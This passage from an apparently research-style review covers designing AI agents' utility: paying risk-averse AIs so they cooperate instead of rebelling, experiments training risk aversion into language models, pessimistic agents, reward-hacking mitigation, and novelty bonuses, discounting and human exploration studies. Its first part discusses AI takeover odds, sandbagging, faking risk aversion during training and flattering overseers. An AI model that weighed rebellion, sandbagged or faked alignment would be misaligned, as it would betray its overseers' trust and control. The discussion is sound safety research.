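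Suppose rebellion has a 50% chance of winning everything and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. If it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that it receives a payment x and a 49% chance that people break their promise. The AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5 × 1

This requires e^(−0.01x) to be below 0.01/0.51, so x must be above 100 × ln 51, or about 393.2. An offer of $394 is therefore enough, no matter how much the AI would gain from a successful rebellion. If the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year, $394 is worth the same as a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day.

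In general, if p is the AI's estimate of the chance of being paid and q its estimate of the chance of a successful rebellion, the offer has to exceed (1/a) × ln[p/(p − q)]. With a = 0.01:

| Chance of being paid | Chance of successful rebellion | Smallest sufficient offer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 99% | 90% | $240 |
| 99% | 98.9% | $690 |
| 90% | 95% | None |

The minimum offer is small unless the two probabilities are almost equal, and no offer works if rebellion is the more likely of the two to succeed. The AI's trust in its developers therefore matters much more than the size of the payment. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may have interests that matter morally. They also want developers to build a public record of keeping such promises.

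An AI can be too risk-averse. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With a risk-aversion coefficient of a = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With a = 0.1, cooperating has 0.51 and stealing 0.63, so the AI steals.

The value of a could be lowered much further than it could be raised. With a = 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about small sums and would value an even chance of $2,001 or nothing at about $1,000. Its price for not rebelling would be about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable if its work were valuable enough.

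### Why exponential utility

One reason to choose this function is that it limits utility. With an unbounded utility function, some prize would always be large enough to make rebellion worthwhile, even if the chance of success were tiny.

Another reason is that past winnings don't affect the AI's choices. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth refuses an even bet to win $60 or lose $50 if it has $100, but accepts it if it has $10,000. An agent with exponential utility and a = 0.01 refuses the bet at any level of wealth. This makes exponential utility a poor description of people, but a safer target for an AI that may accumulate money.

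It also makes the behaviour easier to train, because developers can work out the right choice between two gambles without knowing how much the AI owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts money paid to other copies of itself.

Thornley and MacAskill prefer to train AIs with real money rather than points in a game, because an AI could learn to be cautious about points and remain risk-neutral about paperclips. Since money can buy almost anything an AI might want, they conjecture that training an AI to be cautious about money will shape how it values whatever it would spend the money on.

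### Could a cautious AI do useful work?

An AI that avoids risks with its own money can still take risks for its employer. Thornley and MacAskill compare it to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but whose bonus can encourage bold trades with the fund's money. They also point out that an AI can work just as hard for an extra dollar even when that dollar adds less utility, because utility differences describe how it chooses between gambles, not how hard it works. Rich people may work less only because they dislike effort.

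Paying a misaligned AI might even make it more useful. Such an AI has a reason to do badly on purpose, or *sandbag*, when good work would make rebellion harder. Suppose solving a problem would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe as payment for solving it, while the AI with a = 0.01 would do it for $1.99.

Alex Mallen, a critic in the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, doubts that this is enough. An AI has to take risks with resources if it runs much of a company with trillions of dollars or tries to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Thornley again replies that the AI would be cautious only about its own resources. But it isn't obvious that training on personal gambles would teach an AI to make that distinction.

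Mallen also worries that bribery can only produce work as good as people can measure. This matters most for research on aligning more powerful AIs, where a bad plan may look convincing and people may not get a second chance. Steven Byrnes similarly argued in the same discussion that paying for the plans people like gives the AI a reason to flatter them, and that wanting the money doesn't make honest advice more attractive to the AI than rebellion.

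Thornley replied that developers should separate the two payments. The AI would get its wage for following instructions and not being caught doing anything suspicious, whether or not people adopted its plan. It would get a bonus years later if people were still around and judged its work to have been good. For the AI in the main example, a payment five years away would need to be about $633 instead of $394. Separating the payments gives the AI a better incentive, but only if it expects people to survive and eventually be able to judge its work.

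### AIs that expect to win

A very powerful AI might be almost certain that its rebellion would succeed. The table shows that no payment would then be enough if it trusted its developers any less than it trusted its own plan. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they hope that weaker AIs will come first, including earlier versions of the same system, and that developers can pay these to reveal their misalignment and help with safety research. A weaker AI would have reason to doubt its chances, since an apparent opportunity to escape might be a test.

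Mallen worries that risk aversion would only delay rebellions until they were more likely to work. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether it would remove "warning shots", failed attempts that alert people while they can still respond. The reply was that an AI could sell evidence of its misalignment instead, which would have a similar effect without the damage. For example, developers could give the AI money, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and promise not to punish it for spending the money differently. If it bought something else, such as paperclips, the developers would know it was misaligned.

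Ryan Greenblatt, another critic, suggested that developers might prefer risk-seeking AIs, because these would attempt takeovers that were very unlikely to succeed. Thornley answered that an AI would probably attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 1%, which is a large risk to accept, and that a failed attempt might look like an ordinary malfunction. Greenblatt still thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a deal made in a laboratory, but he guessed that risk-averse AIs would be better than risk-neutral ones.

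Greenblatt also doubted that developers would use the deals well. They might not want to deploy an AI that had admitted to being misaligned, and might keep retraining it until it stopped accepting offers, which could select for AIs with more dangerous motives. A risk-averse AI might also be too cautious to accept any deal.

### Conflicts with good motives

Some goals become more dangerous when an AI is risk-averse about them. Suppose an AI cares only about human welfare and its caution about money extends to welfare. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people a great deal because following it would slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. In an extreme case, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out an even worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unrestricted goal of maximising welfare.

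They argue that paying the AI reduces the problem, because the AI can use its money to soften a catastrophe, and exponential utility makes it care almost as much about softening one as preventing it. If the AI is 90% sure that it could be paid and spend the money even in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that make a catastrophe up to ten times as likely. If it is only 50% sure, it will accept at most a doubling. But some instructions could raise a very small risk a thousandfold, and the AI would have to be 99.9% sure to follow them.

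An AI that mainly wants to follow instructions within certain rules raises fewer difficulties, because its worst outcomes are ones in which it disobeys. Mallen still sees a conflict between risk aversion and good motives, and would treat risk aversion as a backup rather than the main goal. Thornley agrees that it should be a backup. One suggestion is to tell the AI during training to pick the option with the highest expected exponential utility. An AI that already follows instructions would then choose correctly without changing what it wants, while a misaligned one might become risk-averse.

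Risk-averse training could also change an AI's character. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it deceptive in unrelated conversations. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that risk-averse training might make an AI unambitious or easily satisfied, but might also make it timid or full of regret, and they call for experiments to find out.

### Could an AI reason its way out?

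A risk-averse AI might prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. That looks foolish, so a sophisticated AI might decide to stop being risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI's preferences would be strange but consistent. These preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody could exploit the AI with a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off.

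A common argument against risk aversion is that a bet worth refusing once can be worth accepting many times, because wins and losses tend to even out. This can hold for an agent with logarithmic utility, but not for one with exponential utility, which refuses a bet with payoff X when the average of e^(−aX) is above 1. For two independent copies of the bet, that average is squared, which puts it further above 1. With a = 0.01, a 50-50 bet to win $60 or lose $50 has an average of 1.10. Two of these bets have an average of 1.21, and the agent likes a hundred of them even less.

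Consistency removes one reason for an AI to change its preferences, but its attitude to money also depends on what it can use money for. Wei Dai raised this problem in the discussion, using the example of an AI that expects a winner-takes-all war. Extra resources are almost useless to the AI until it nearly has enough to win, when they become extremely valuable, so it would gamble to get them. Thornley agreed that the AI's attitude to resources would then depend on how they affected its chance of winning. But he argued that it would be cautious again if it saw even a fairly small chance that resources could make defeat less bad.

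Wei Dai also asked what such an AI would do if an enemy threatened it. Thornley answered that its developers can watch it more closely than an outsider can, so their promises and penalties would be more credible. Outsiders can't make up for a lack of trust by offering more, because the AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developers to a 50% chance of the universe from someone else. The developers would have the same problem if the AI trusted an outsider more.

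### Paying an AI while it learns

Thornley and MacAskill propose several ways to train risk aversion, including describing it in the document that sets out the AI's intended character and letting the AI choose between gambles for real money. Their most unusual method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, keeps the ordinary rewards and adds payments that the AI can see. Developers calculate each payment so that it raises utility in proportion to the reward.

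For example, suppose the AI starts with no money, each completed task has a reward of 1, and each reward is meant to add 0.1 to the AI's utility. Ignoring discounting, the first task pays $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31, because each extra dollar adds less utility. No payment for a tenth task could add another 0.1, so a longer run needs a smaller increase in utility per reward. With these payments, whatever raises the AI's expected reward also raises its expected exponential utility, and the developers don't need to know any of the probabilities.

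Because of this exact match, an AI that ignored the money and cared only about reward would behave the same way during training, so developers couldn't tell from its behaviour which of the two it had learned to value. The method also has no effect on risk attitudes on tasks that can only succeed or fail, unless developers add something else for the AI to weigh, such as a bet on its own success.

An AI that already had ambitious plans might pretend to be risk-averse until its training ended. Mallen considers this problem about as serious here as in other kinds of alignment training. Thornley and MacAskill think it is less serious here because risk aversion is a broad target. An AI can have any goal, so long as it prefers a likely small payment to a less likely takeover. They also expect AIs to learn risk aversion quickly. Betley and colleagues found that 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o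 choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. If an AI becomes risk-averse before it has long-term plans, it has no reason to fake risk aversion, but nobody knows whether future AIs will develop in that order.

### From small stakes to enormous ones

Developers can train an AI on small gambles but can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones. They trained language models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered them hypothetical gambles with far larger prizes. The stakes covered 98 orders of magnitude.

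Each question offered a "cooperate" option with a better chance of a moderate gain and a "rebel" option with a worse chance of a much larger one. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) reprint a question with medium stakes. The model has $70,000 and must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the chosen gamble fails, the model loses everything. The average net gain is about $679,000 for the riskier option and $14,000 for the safer one. But with a = 0.01, the chance of losing everything is almost all that matters, so the safer option is correct.

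The main model was Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often it chose the safe option at astronomical stakes:

| Training | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating 1,000 worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with 300 questions replaced by exact ties | about 70% |
| Learning from 600 pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations | 39% |

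Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in one model each from the Gemma and Llama families. They also trained a model to score answers. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above reasoning that was risk-neutral or too cautious 99.6% of the time, so recognising the right reasoning was evidently easier than producing it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion generalises, but not consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even the best models failed to choose the safe option about 30% of the time. The questions were also easier in one respect than the situation they represent, because the money was imaginary and the models had no known plans of their own to protect.

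Dhoot and colleagues tried to instil risk aversion as a character trait. They wrote twelve short "constitutions" in the first person, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model that could see the constitution acted as a teacher, and a student copy learned to respond the same way without seeing it. The student trained on 960 open-ended situations but no menus of numerical gambles, so the test format was new to it.

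Dhoot and colleagues used two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the original test, their models were competitive with models trained on its format. When they changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task, the best student of each Qwen model chose correctly 90% or 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the earlier methods. Picking the best of twelve students probably overstates how well the new method works, and on the Gemma models the earlier methods did as well or better.

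Statements about what the model is like worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation. More detail didn't reliably help, and extra worked examples usually made the results worse.

One side effect was that the student of the largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. Another was that all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. That might reduce some risks, as short-sighted training is meant to, but it was not a goal here. Desire for power changed only slightly, and general knowledge hardly changed.

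### Agents that expect the worst

An agent can also be cautious because of what it believes. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) study an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which believes a very bad reward, −L, is possible. Once it has earned high rewards for a long time, it sees familiar behaviour as safe but thinks a new scheme might lead to −L.

Suppose familiar behaviour brings a reward of 0.9 per step and a new trick would bring 1. If L is 100 and the agent believes the trick has a 1% chance of bringing −100 instead, the trick's expected reward is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the agent doesn't try it. The agent is still maximising expected reward, and its caution comes entirely from its belief in a possible reward that its designer knows can't occur.

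Such an agent would rarely explore, so it relies on a mentor that is known to be safe. The mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a threshold, and also guides exploration, which becomes less frequent over time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with its best mentor shrinks towards zero. They also prove that the agent's own policy won't cause any event that a sufficiently simple program can recognise, unless a mentor has already caused it. The designer doesn't have to list the dangerous events in advance, but the guarantee doesn't cover complicated events or mistakes that a mentor has already made.

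An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), put the pessimism into the agent's objective. Its agent considers a set of plausible models of the world and picks the policy that does best under the worst of them. A larger set makes the agent more cautious. The agent also needs a mentor, because expecting the worst from anything unfamiliar gives it little reason to explore.

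These results apply to idealised agents. A pessimistic agent is guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor in the long run, but it may not discover the surprising strategies that make reinforcement learning valuable, because a harmful trick and a useful new idea can look equally unfamiliar.

Researchers have applied similar ideas to more practical problems. A language model can write several answers and return the one that a reward model scores highest, but the more answers it chooses from, the more likely it is to return one that the reward model overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts random network distillation to this problem by using the prediction error, originally a novelty bonus, as a penalty on unfamiliar answers. The paper proves that this helps in a simplified setting that is not meant to be a realistic model of language. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward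 Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains an agent against the worst case for its true reward, and reports better worst-case performance than earlier methods in several environments.

### Giving uncertain rewards less weight

Pessimism about everything unfamiliar is too broad if only some rewards are unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes giving each reward less weight the more uncertain it is. This is separate from discounting for delay, and the discount factor γ stays the same.

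The method measures uncertainty in two ways. The agent trains several networks to estimate the value of each action, and a wide spread in their estimates suggests that the agent has too little experience. Several annotators also rate each action, and a wide spread in their ratings suggests that the goal itself is ambiguous. If five networks all value one action at 10, the standard deviation is 0. If they value another at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, the mean is still 10 but the standard deviation is 7.9. An ordinary agent treats the two actions alike, while Singha's agent gives the second a lower score. Singha proves that learning with these adjusted rewards still converges to a single solution.

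In tests against nine other methods, this method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. That figure comes from small grid worlds, but Singha also reports good results on two simulated walking and hopping tasks. When 10% to 30% noise was added to the ratings, the method's safety violations stayed close to zero, while violations under the other methods rose steadily. The agent still performed competitively on tasks where the reward was correct.

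The annotators were simulated, however, and the method assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where the networks or annotators disagree. One of Singha's own examples shows how this assumption can fail. A cleaning robot rewarded for visible cleanliness might hide the rubbish. If the annotators see only a tidy room, they will all rate it highly, and with enough training the networks will agree as well. The robot would then give full weight to an incorrect reward.

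## What happens when the three are combined

The formula for internal utility has separate settings for novelty (β), discounting (γ) and risk (ρ), but each one changes the effect of the others, as a few small calculations show. A designer therefore can't tune them independently.

### The caterpillar and the bush

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate exploration with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives it a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush usually has no food, but 10% of the time it has food worth 150 per step. Moving between the two plants takes a step and reduces its reward by 5. The caterpillar knows the odds but has to try eating at the bush to find out whether it has food.

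Staying on the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − γ). Going to look is worth

−5 + γ × [0.1 × 150/(1 − γ) + 0.9 × (−5γ + 21γ²/(1 − γ))]

The first term in the square brackets is for a caterpillar that finds food and stays there. The second is for one that finds nothing, walks back and eats the weed from then on. With γ at 0.95, looking is worth 600 and staying on the weed is worth 420. The two are equal when γ is about 0.815, and below that the caterpillar should never look. It has no novelty bonus, so its only reason to explore is the value of information, and γ determines how much of that value it counts.

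Many common algorithms ignore this value because, as Lidayan and colleagues point out, they act as if their present beliefs were final. With γ at 0.95, a caterpillar using such an algorithm would value eating the weed forever at 420, moving to the bush permanently at 280, and going back and forth at −100, so it would stay on the weed. No discount factor would change this, because the bush gives only 15 per step on average.

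A novelty bonus could make the caterpillar go to the bush. The table shows how large a one-off reward for first reaching the bush would have to be, if the caterpillar knows the bonus won't be repeated.

| γ | Bonus needed if it plans for what it will learn | Bonus needed if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.4 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 50 |
| 0.95 | none | 140 |
| 0.99 | none | 620 |

A higher γ makes exploration more attractive to the first caterpillar and less attractive to the second, which expects to be stuck with whatever it finds. A designer who changes γ may therefore have to change β too, and whether to raise or lower it depends on how the agent plans.

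### The Gittins index

The statistician John Gittins solved a simpler version of this problem in the 1970s. An agent has several options with unknown rewards and can switch between them at no cost. Gittins showed that it can calculate a number for each option separately, the *Gittins index*, and always choose the option with the highest one. The index is the largest value that any rule for when to stop can give to this ratio:

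expected discounted reward until stopping / expected discounted number of steps until stopping

For the bush, the best rule is to stop after one try if there is no food and otherwise continue forever. If travel were free and instant, the bush's index would be

[0.1 × 150/(1 − γ)] / [0.9 + 0.1/(1 − γ)] = 15/(1 − 0.9γ)

The index is 15 when γ is 0, about 27 when γ is 0.5, and about 103 when γ is 0.95. It exceeds the weed's 21 once γ is above about 0.32. The difference between the index and the mean reward of 15 is in effect the ideal novelty bonus, and the discount factor determines its size. But the result depends on exponential discounting and switching without penalty, so the travel penalty alone rules it out for the original caterpillar.

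Discounting can also help exploration. In the alarm example of Viteri and colleagues, inspecting the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. An agent rewarded for information gain inspects under any discount factor below 1, because earlier information counts for more. Without discounting, inspecting doesn't increase the agent's average total reward, because an agent that waits without inspecting eventually gains the same 2 bits on average.

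Other rewards for learning fail when the agent is patient. For example, if the reward is the total amount by which the agent's probabilities change, learning four yes-or-no facts at once earns 1.875, while learning only three of them one after another earns 3, so a patient agent chooses to learn three facts instead of four.

### Separate discount factors for novelty

An agent may need a longer horizon for points than for novelty, because novelty bonuses arrive often while the points in a hard game may be hundreds of steps away. The RND agent of Burda and colleagues learns a separate value for each kind of reward and adds the two.

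The novelty return and the points return can also end at different times. Burda and colleagues give the example of a player, Alice, who tries a difficult manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If her return stops at "game over", she may be too cautious to try, although failing only means she has to replay the game. They therefore let the novelty return continue into the next game. If the points return also continued, the agent might repeatedly collect an easy reward, die on purpose and start again.

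In *Montezuma's Revenge*, raising γ for points from 0.99 to 0.999 while keeping γ for novelty at 0.99 greatly improved the score. Raising both made it worse. Separating the value estimates didn't help by itself, so the gain seems to have come from the longer horizon for points. These results are noisy, and Burda and colleagues found a large discrepancy when they repeated the best setting with ten new random seeds.

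Two discount factors also make the agent's preferences inconsistent over time. With these settings, a novelty bonus 100 steps away has 40% of the weight relative to points that it would have if both were immediate. If the agent will face a choice in 100 steps between 1 point and a bonus worth 2, it plans to take the point (discounted value 0.90, against 0.73 for the bonus), but when the time comes it takes the bonus.

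*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that this problem is general. Under a set of appealing axioms, no reward that depends only on the present state and action can combine objectives with different discount factors. The agent must remember something about the past, such as how far the weight on novelty has fallen. Pitis proposes a scheme with only one extra parameter per objective.

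The agent in *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) learns 32 policies, each with its own pair of β and γ. The policies that weight novelty most have the shortest horizons, and the policy with β = 0 has the longest. Each policy applies the same γ to novelty and points, which avoids the reversal above. A separate controller learns from the undiscounted game score which policy, and in effect which utility function, to use for each game played.

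Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. The controller also helped R2D2, an agent with no novelty bonus, which beat the benchmark on 54 games instead of 52 when the controller could choose its discount factor. The best combination of novelty weight and discount factor varied from game to game. *Skiing*, which gives its reward only at the end, needed a very long horizon, while *Hero* generally favoured a high novelty weight and a short horizon. In *Gravitar*, the agent began with policies that had a high novelty weight and a short horizon, and later moved to ones with a longer horizon and more weight on the game score.

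Learning the two values in separate networks also helped. Badia and colleagues tested this in a room that was empty except for one coin, which ended the episode when collected. A policy without curiosity should go straight to the coin, while a very curious one should avoid it and visit every other square. A single network had trouble learning both as the novelty weight grew, and separate networks largely fixed this. *Adventurer* (2025), another novelty-seeking agent, also learns from the two rewards separately.

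Some language model training does the opposite and discounts only the extrinsic reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the reward for a correct answer, so the answer is worth more if the model reaches it sooner. It does not discount the reward for correct formatting, which it classes as intrinsic.

### Caution that wears off

Discounting also interacts with risk aversion. If a gamble X is t steps away, discounting multiplies it by γᵗ, and its value to an agent with exponential utility is

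−(1/a) ln 𝔼[e^(−aγᵗX)] = γᵗ × {−(1/(aγᵗ)) ln 𝔼[e^(−aγᵗX)]}

The part in braces is the usual certainty equivalent with the coefficient a replaced by aγᵗ. If γ is 0.99, the coefficient falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps and below 1% after 500, so the agent is cautious about early gambles but almost risk-neutral about distant ones.

An immediate even chance of 100 or 0 is worth 38 to an agent with a = 0.01. If the gamble is 100 steps away, the agent would swap it only for a certain reward of at least 45.5 at that same step. So if the alternative is a certain 42 at that step, the agent plans to gamble. But if it applies its original coefficient again when the step arrives, it takes the 42. Exponential discounting and exponential utility without discounting are both time-consistent, but their combination is not. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes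 with discounted cost* (2012) gives a similar example, in which a preference changes only because time has passed.

The agent can stick to its plan if it lowers its risk coefficient at each step on a set schedule. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) derives a Bellman equation for this. The best policy then depends on the time step even if the task never ends, so the agent might refuse a gamble at step 0 and accept the same one at step 100. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that such policies may eventually stop changing.

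The nested version of the objective keeps the coefficient at a, so it assigns the gamble a value of 38 whenever it arrives and then discounts that amount. The agent therefore prefers the 42 both in advance and at the time. According to *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), the nested objective always has a best policy that doesn't change with time. That policy is best for the nested value, but not necessarily for the total discounted reward.

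Another solution is to stop discounting. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) shows that if a task is sure to end eventually, an agent with exponential utility over its total undiscounted reward has an optimal policy that stays the same over time. The paper suggests that this objective may suit many risk-averse applications better than a discounted one.

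It also matters whether γ represents time discounting or the chance of surviving each step. A guaranteed reward of 100 in 100 steps, discounted at 0.99 per step, is worth 36.6. If γ is instead the chance of surviving each step, the agent has a 36.6% chance of getting 100. A risk-neutral agent values the two equally. An agent with a = 0.01 still values the discounted reward at 36.6, because it is guaranteed, but values the chance of 100 at only 26.3. If a designer uses discounting to represent danger, the agent will therefore be less cautious about that danger than its risk setting suggests.

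### Curiosity against caution

A novelty bonus draws an agent towards unknown options, while risk aversion usually keeps it away from them. With γ at 0.95, a caterpillar that goes to the bush gets a return of 2,845 if there is food and about 351 if there isn't, compared with a certain 420 on the weed. The table shows the best plan for caterpillars that apply exponential utility either once to the whole return or afresh at every step.

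| Coefficient a | Applied to the whole return | Applied at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Looks at once | Looks at once |
| 0.001 | Eats 12 times, then looks | Looks at once |
| 0.01 | Eats 57 times, then looks | Never looks |

The caterpillar goes after eating 57 times because discounting has shrunk the stakes, not because it has learned anything new about the bush. The loss from finding no food, discounted to the start, would be about 69 if it went immediately but only about 4 if it went after 57 steps.

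The caterpillar that never looks has a more lasting problem, because it gathers no evidence and so keeps believing there is a 10% chance of food, even if the bush is full. Similarly, an agent that avoids a safe bridge because it believes the bridge might collapse never learns that it is safe, and more experience of other places doesn't help.

Risk-seeking has the opposite effect. With γ at 0.8, looking is worth 100.5 on average and staying 105, so a risk-neutral caterpillar stays. It looks if a is slightly negative, below about −0.0003. Jonnalagadda and colleagues allow risk-seeking in their algorithm and note that a mild setting adds a reward for variance.

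*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives a formula in which a risk-averse agent acts as if the odds were worse than they are, with a penalty that limits how far the odds can shift. Given the even chance of 100 or 0, an agent with a = 0.01 acts as if its chance of winning were 27%. A risk-seeking agent with a = −0.01 is in effect optimistic, acting as if the chance were 73%.

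A risk-seeking agent doesn't necessarily explore, though, because it also prefers gambles whose odds it already knows. It might keep tossing a fair coin forever. To turn risk-seeking into an exploration bonus, a designer has to apply it only to the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. The agent first works out the average return in each world it considers possible, then is risk-seeking only about the spread between those averages. It therefore gets no bonus for tossing a coin it knows is fair. If it knows that a coin always lands the same way but not which way, it gets a bonus for the first toss only.

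The choice of risk measure then determines how quickly the bonus fades. If an option's rewards have variance σ², the agent's belief about their average has a variance of roughly σ²/n after n tries. Exponential utility with a fixed coefficient adds a bonus proportional to σ²/n. Kolter and Ng proved that a bonus shrinking at this rate fades too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Averaging over the best half of the possibilities adds about 0.8σ/√n, which has the same form as the usual bonus based on visit counts.

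Hau and colleagues apply the same aversion to chance and ignorance together. They assume that the unknown probabilities are drawn afresh at every step, and prove that the agent can then plan with their average. The assumption makes the problem much easier to solve, but it also means that the agent can't reduce its ignorance by exploring.

### What the designer has to specify

Values for β, γ and a don't fully define an objective. The designer also has to settle the following:

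- **What the risk measure covers.** Suppose an action gives either 100 points and nothing new, or no points and a novelty bonus worth 60, with equal probability. Averaged over the worse half of outcomes, the total is 60, so the agent prefers this to a certain 50 points. The bonus has acted as insurance against failure. If the risk measure covers only the points and the average bonus of 30 is added afterwards, the action is worth 30 and the agent takes the 50.
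- **Which uncertainty counts as risk.** Aversion to chance and curiosity about the unknown are compatible if the objective treats them separately. A single coefficient for both makes the agent either avoid what it doesn't know or enjoy gambling.
- **When the agent applies the risk measure.** If it applies the measure once to a discounted return, its state generally has to include the discount so far as well as the reward so far, as in the method of Moghimi and Ku.
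- **When each return ends.** Points may stop at "game over" while novelty carries on. If the two also have different discount factors, the designer has to decide whether the agent should follow its original plan or its current preferences.
- **Whether the bonus runs out.** *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends a bonus that fades to zero, since a lasting one may bias the final policy.
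- **The units of reward.** Multiplying every reward by 10, bonuses included, makes an agent with exponential utility behave as if a were ten times larger. *Adventurer* continually rescales its bonus to match the extrinsic reward. If exponential utility covered the total, this rescaling would also change how cautious the agent was about novelty.

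## Evidence from people and animals

A designer can look up an artificial agent's novelty weight, discount factor and risk measure. Researchers who study people and animals have to infer them from behaviour, usually by fitting a model to choices. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, fitted a typical one. It keeps a value Q for each option, moves that value towards each reward the person receives, and converts the values into choice probabilities with a rule called *softmax*:

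probability of choosing an option ∝ e^(bQ)

Here b measures how consistently the person picks the option with the highest value. If two options differ in value by 0.2 and b is 5, the person has a 73% chance of picking the better one. To fit the model, a computer searches for the parameters that maximise the *likelihood*, which is the probability the model gives to the choices the person made. A model with more parameters nearly always fits better, so researchers compare models by penalising extra parameters or by testing each model on choices that they left out of the fitting.

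Sometimes a change in one parameter can make up for a change in another, so the data can't show which is responsible. Such parameters are *non-identifiable*. In the formula above, halving every value and doubling b leaves all the probabilities the same, so a person with strong preferences who chooses erratically looks just like one with weak preferences who chooses consistently. *Beyond reward learning deficits* (2025) found a similar problem in 10,000 simulated agents, which explored a lot if they were strongly attracted to uncertain options or if their choices were noisy. More data from the same experiment may not solve the problem, because telling the parameters apart requires a situation in which they lead to different choices.

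### A bonus of four pence

Wittmann and colleagues asked 15 people to choose repeatedly between four landscape pictures. Each picture had its own fixed chance of paying £1, which participants could learn only by choosing it. On a fifth of the trials, a new picture replaced one of the four. Participants had seen half of the pictures beforehand, but without any payoffs, so unfamiliar pictures were no more valuable or uncertain than familiar ones.

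People still favoured the unfamiliar pictures. In the fitted model, these started with an average value of £0.41, compared with £0.37 for familiar ones, a novelty bonus of about 4 pence. Participants kept only a fifth of their winnings, so the bonus was worth less than a penny in real money. It affected only the starting value and faded as the person learned what the picture paid. Across people, the bonus ranged from −17% to 53% of a familiar picture's starting value, so some people avoided novelty.

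Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating reward, rose and fell with the model's prediction errors. The part of the error that came from the novelty bonus correlated with activity in an overlapping area, and people with larger novelty bonuses showed a stronger response. This suggests that the brain processes novelty partly as a reward. But the evidence is correlational, and Wittmann and colleagues accept that the choices may have originated elsewhere in the brain.

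People may use novelty as a simple sign of uncertainty, because unfamiliar things in nature are usually uncertain. That could explain why people don't always seek uncertainty when nothing looks new. In *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* (2011), people chose between six options with changing payoffs, and a model with a bonus for uncertainty fitted their choices worse than one without it.

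### Novelty and surprise do different jobs

Exploring a new place takes many steps, unlike choosing between pictures, which takes one. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) gave 12 people a maze made of images, in which they had to find a goal image. Each image had four buttons for moving to other images. Seven images formed a path to the goal. At each of these, one button led forwards, two led to one of three trap images, and one did nothing.

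Participants took 118 clicks on average to reach the goal, although they got no feedback on their progress along the way. Random clicking would have taken about 10,000. Novelty could have guided them, because they kept falling into the traps and so had seen the images furthest along the path least often.

After participants had found the goal five times, the researchers swapped two images on the path without telling them. People quickly relearned the buttons for those two images and kept using what they knew about the rest. Of the 13 models that Xu and colleagues compared, the best used novelty as a reward and surprise to set the learning rate. That rate was 0.06 after an expected event and more than eight times higher after a very surprising one. The model predicted 51% of the choices participants made before first reaching the goal, compared with 46% for the best model that treated surprise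 as the reward and 25% for guessing.

Electrical recordings from ten participants also distinguished surprise from novelty. The signal's correlation with surprise appeared about 300 milliseconds after an image, while its correlation with novelty began at around 200 milliseconds, lasted longer and later reversed.

In this maze, though, following novelty was a good way to find the goal, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would still follow it when it didn't help.

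### Exploring when it doesn't help

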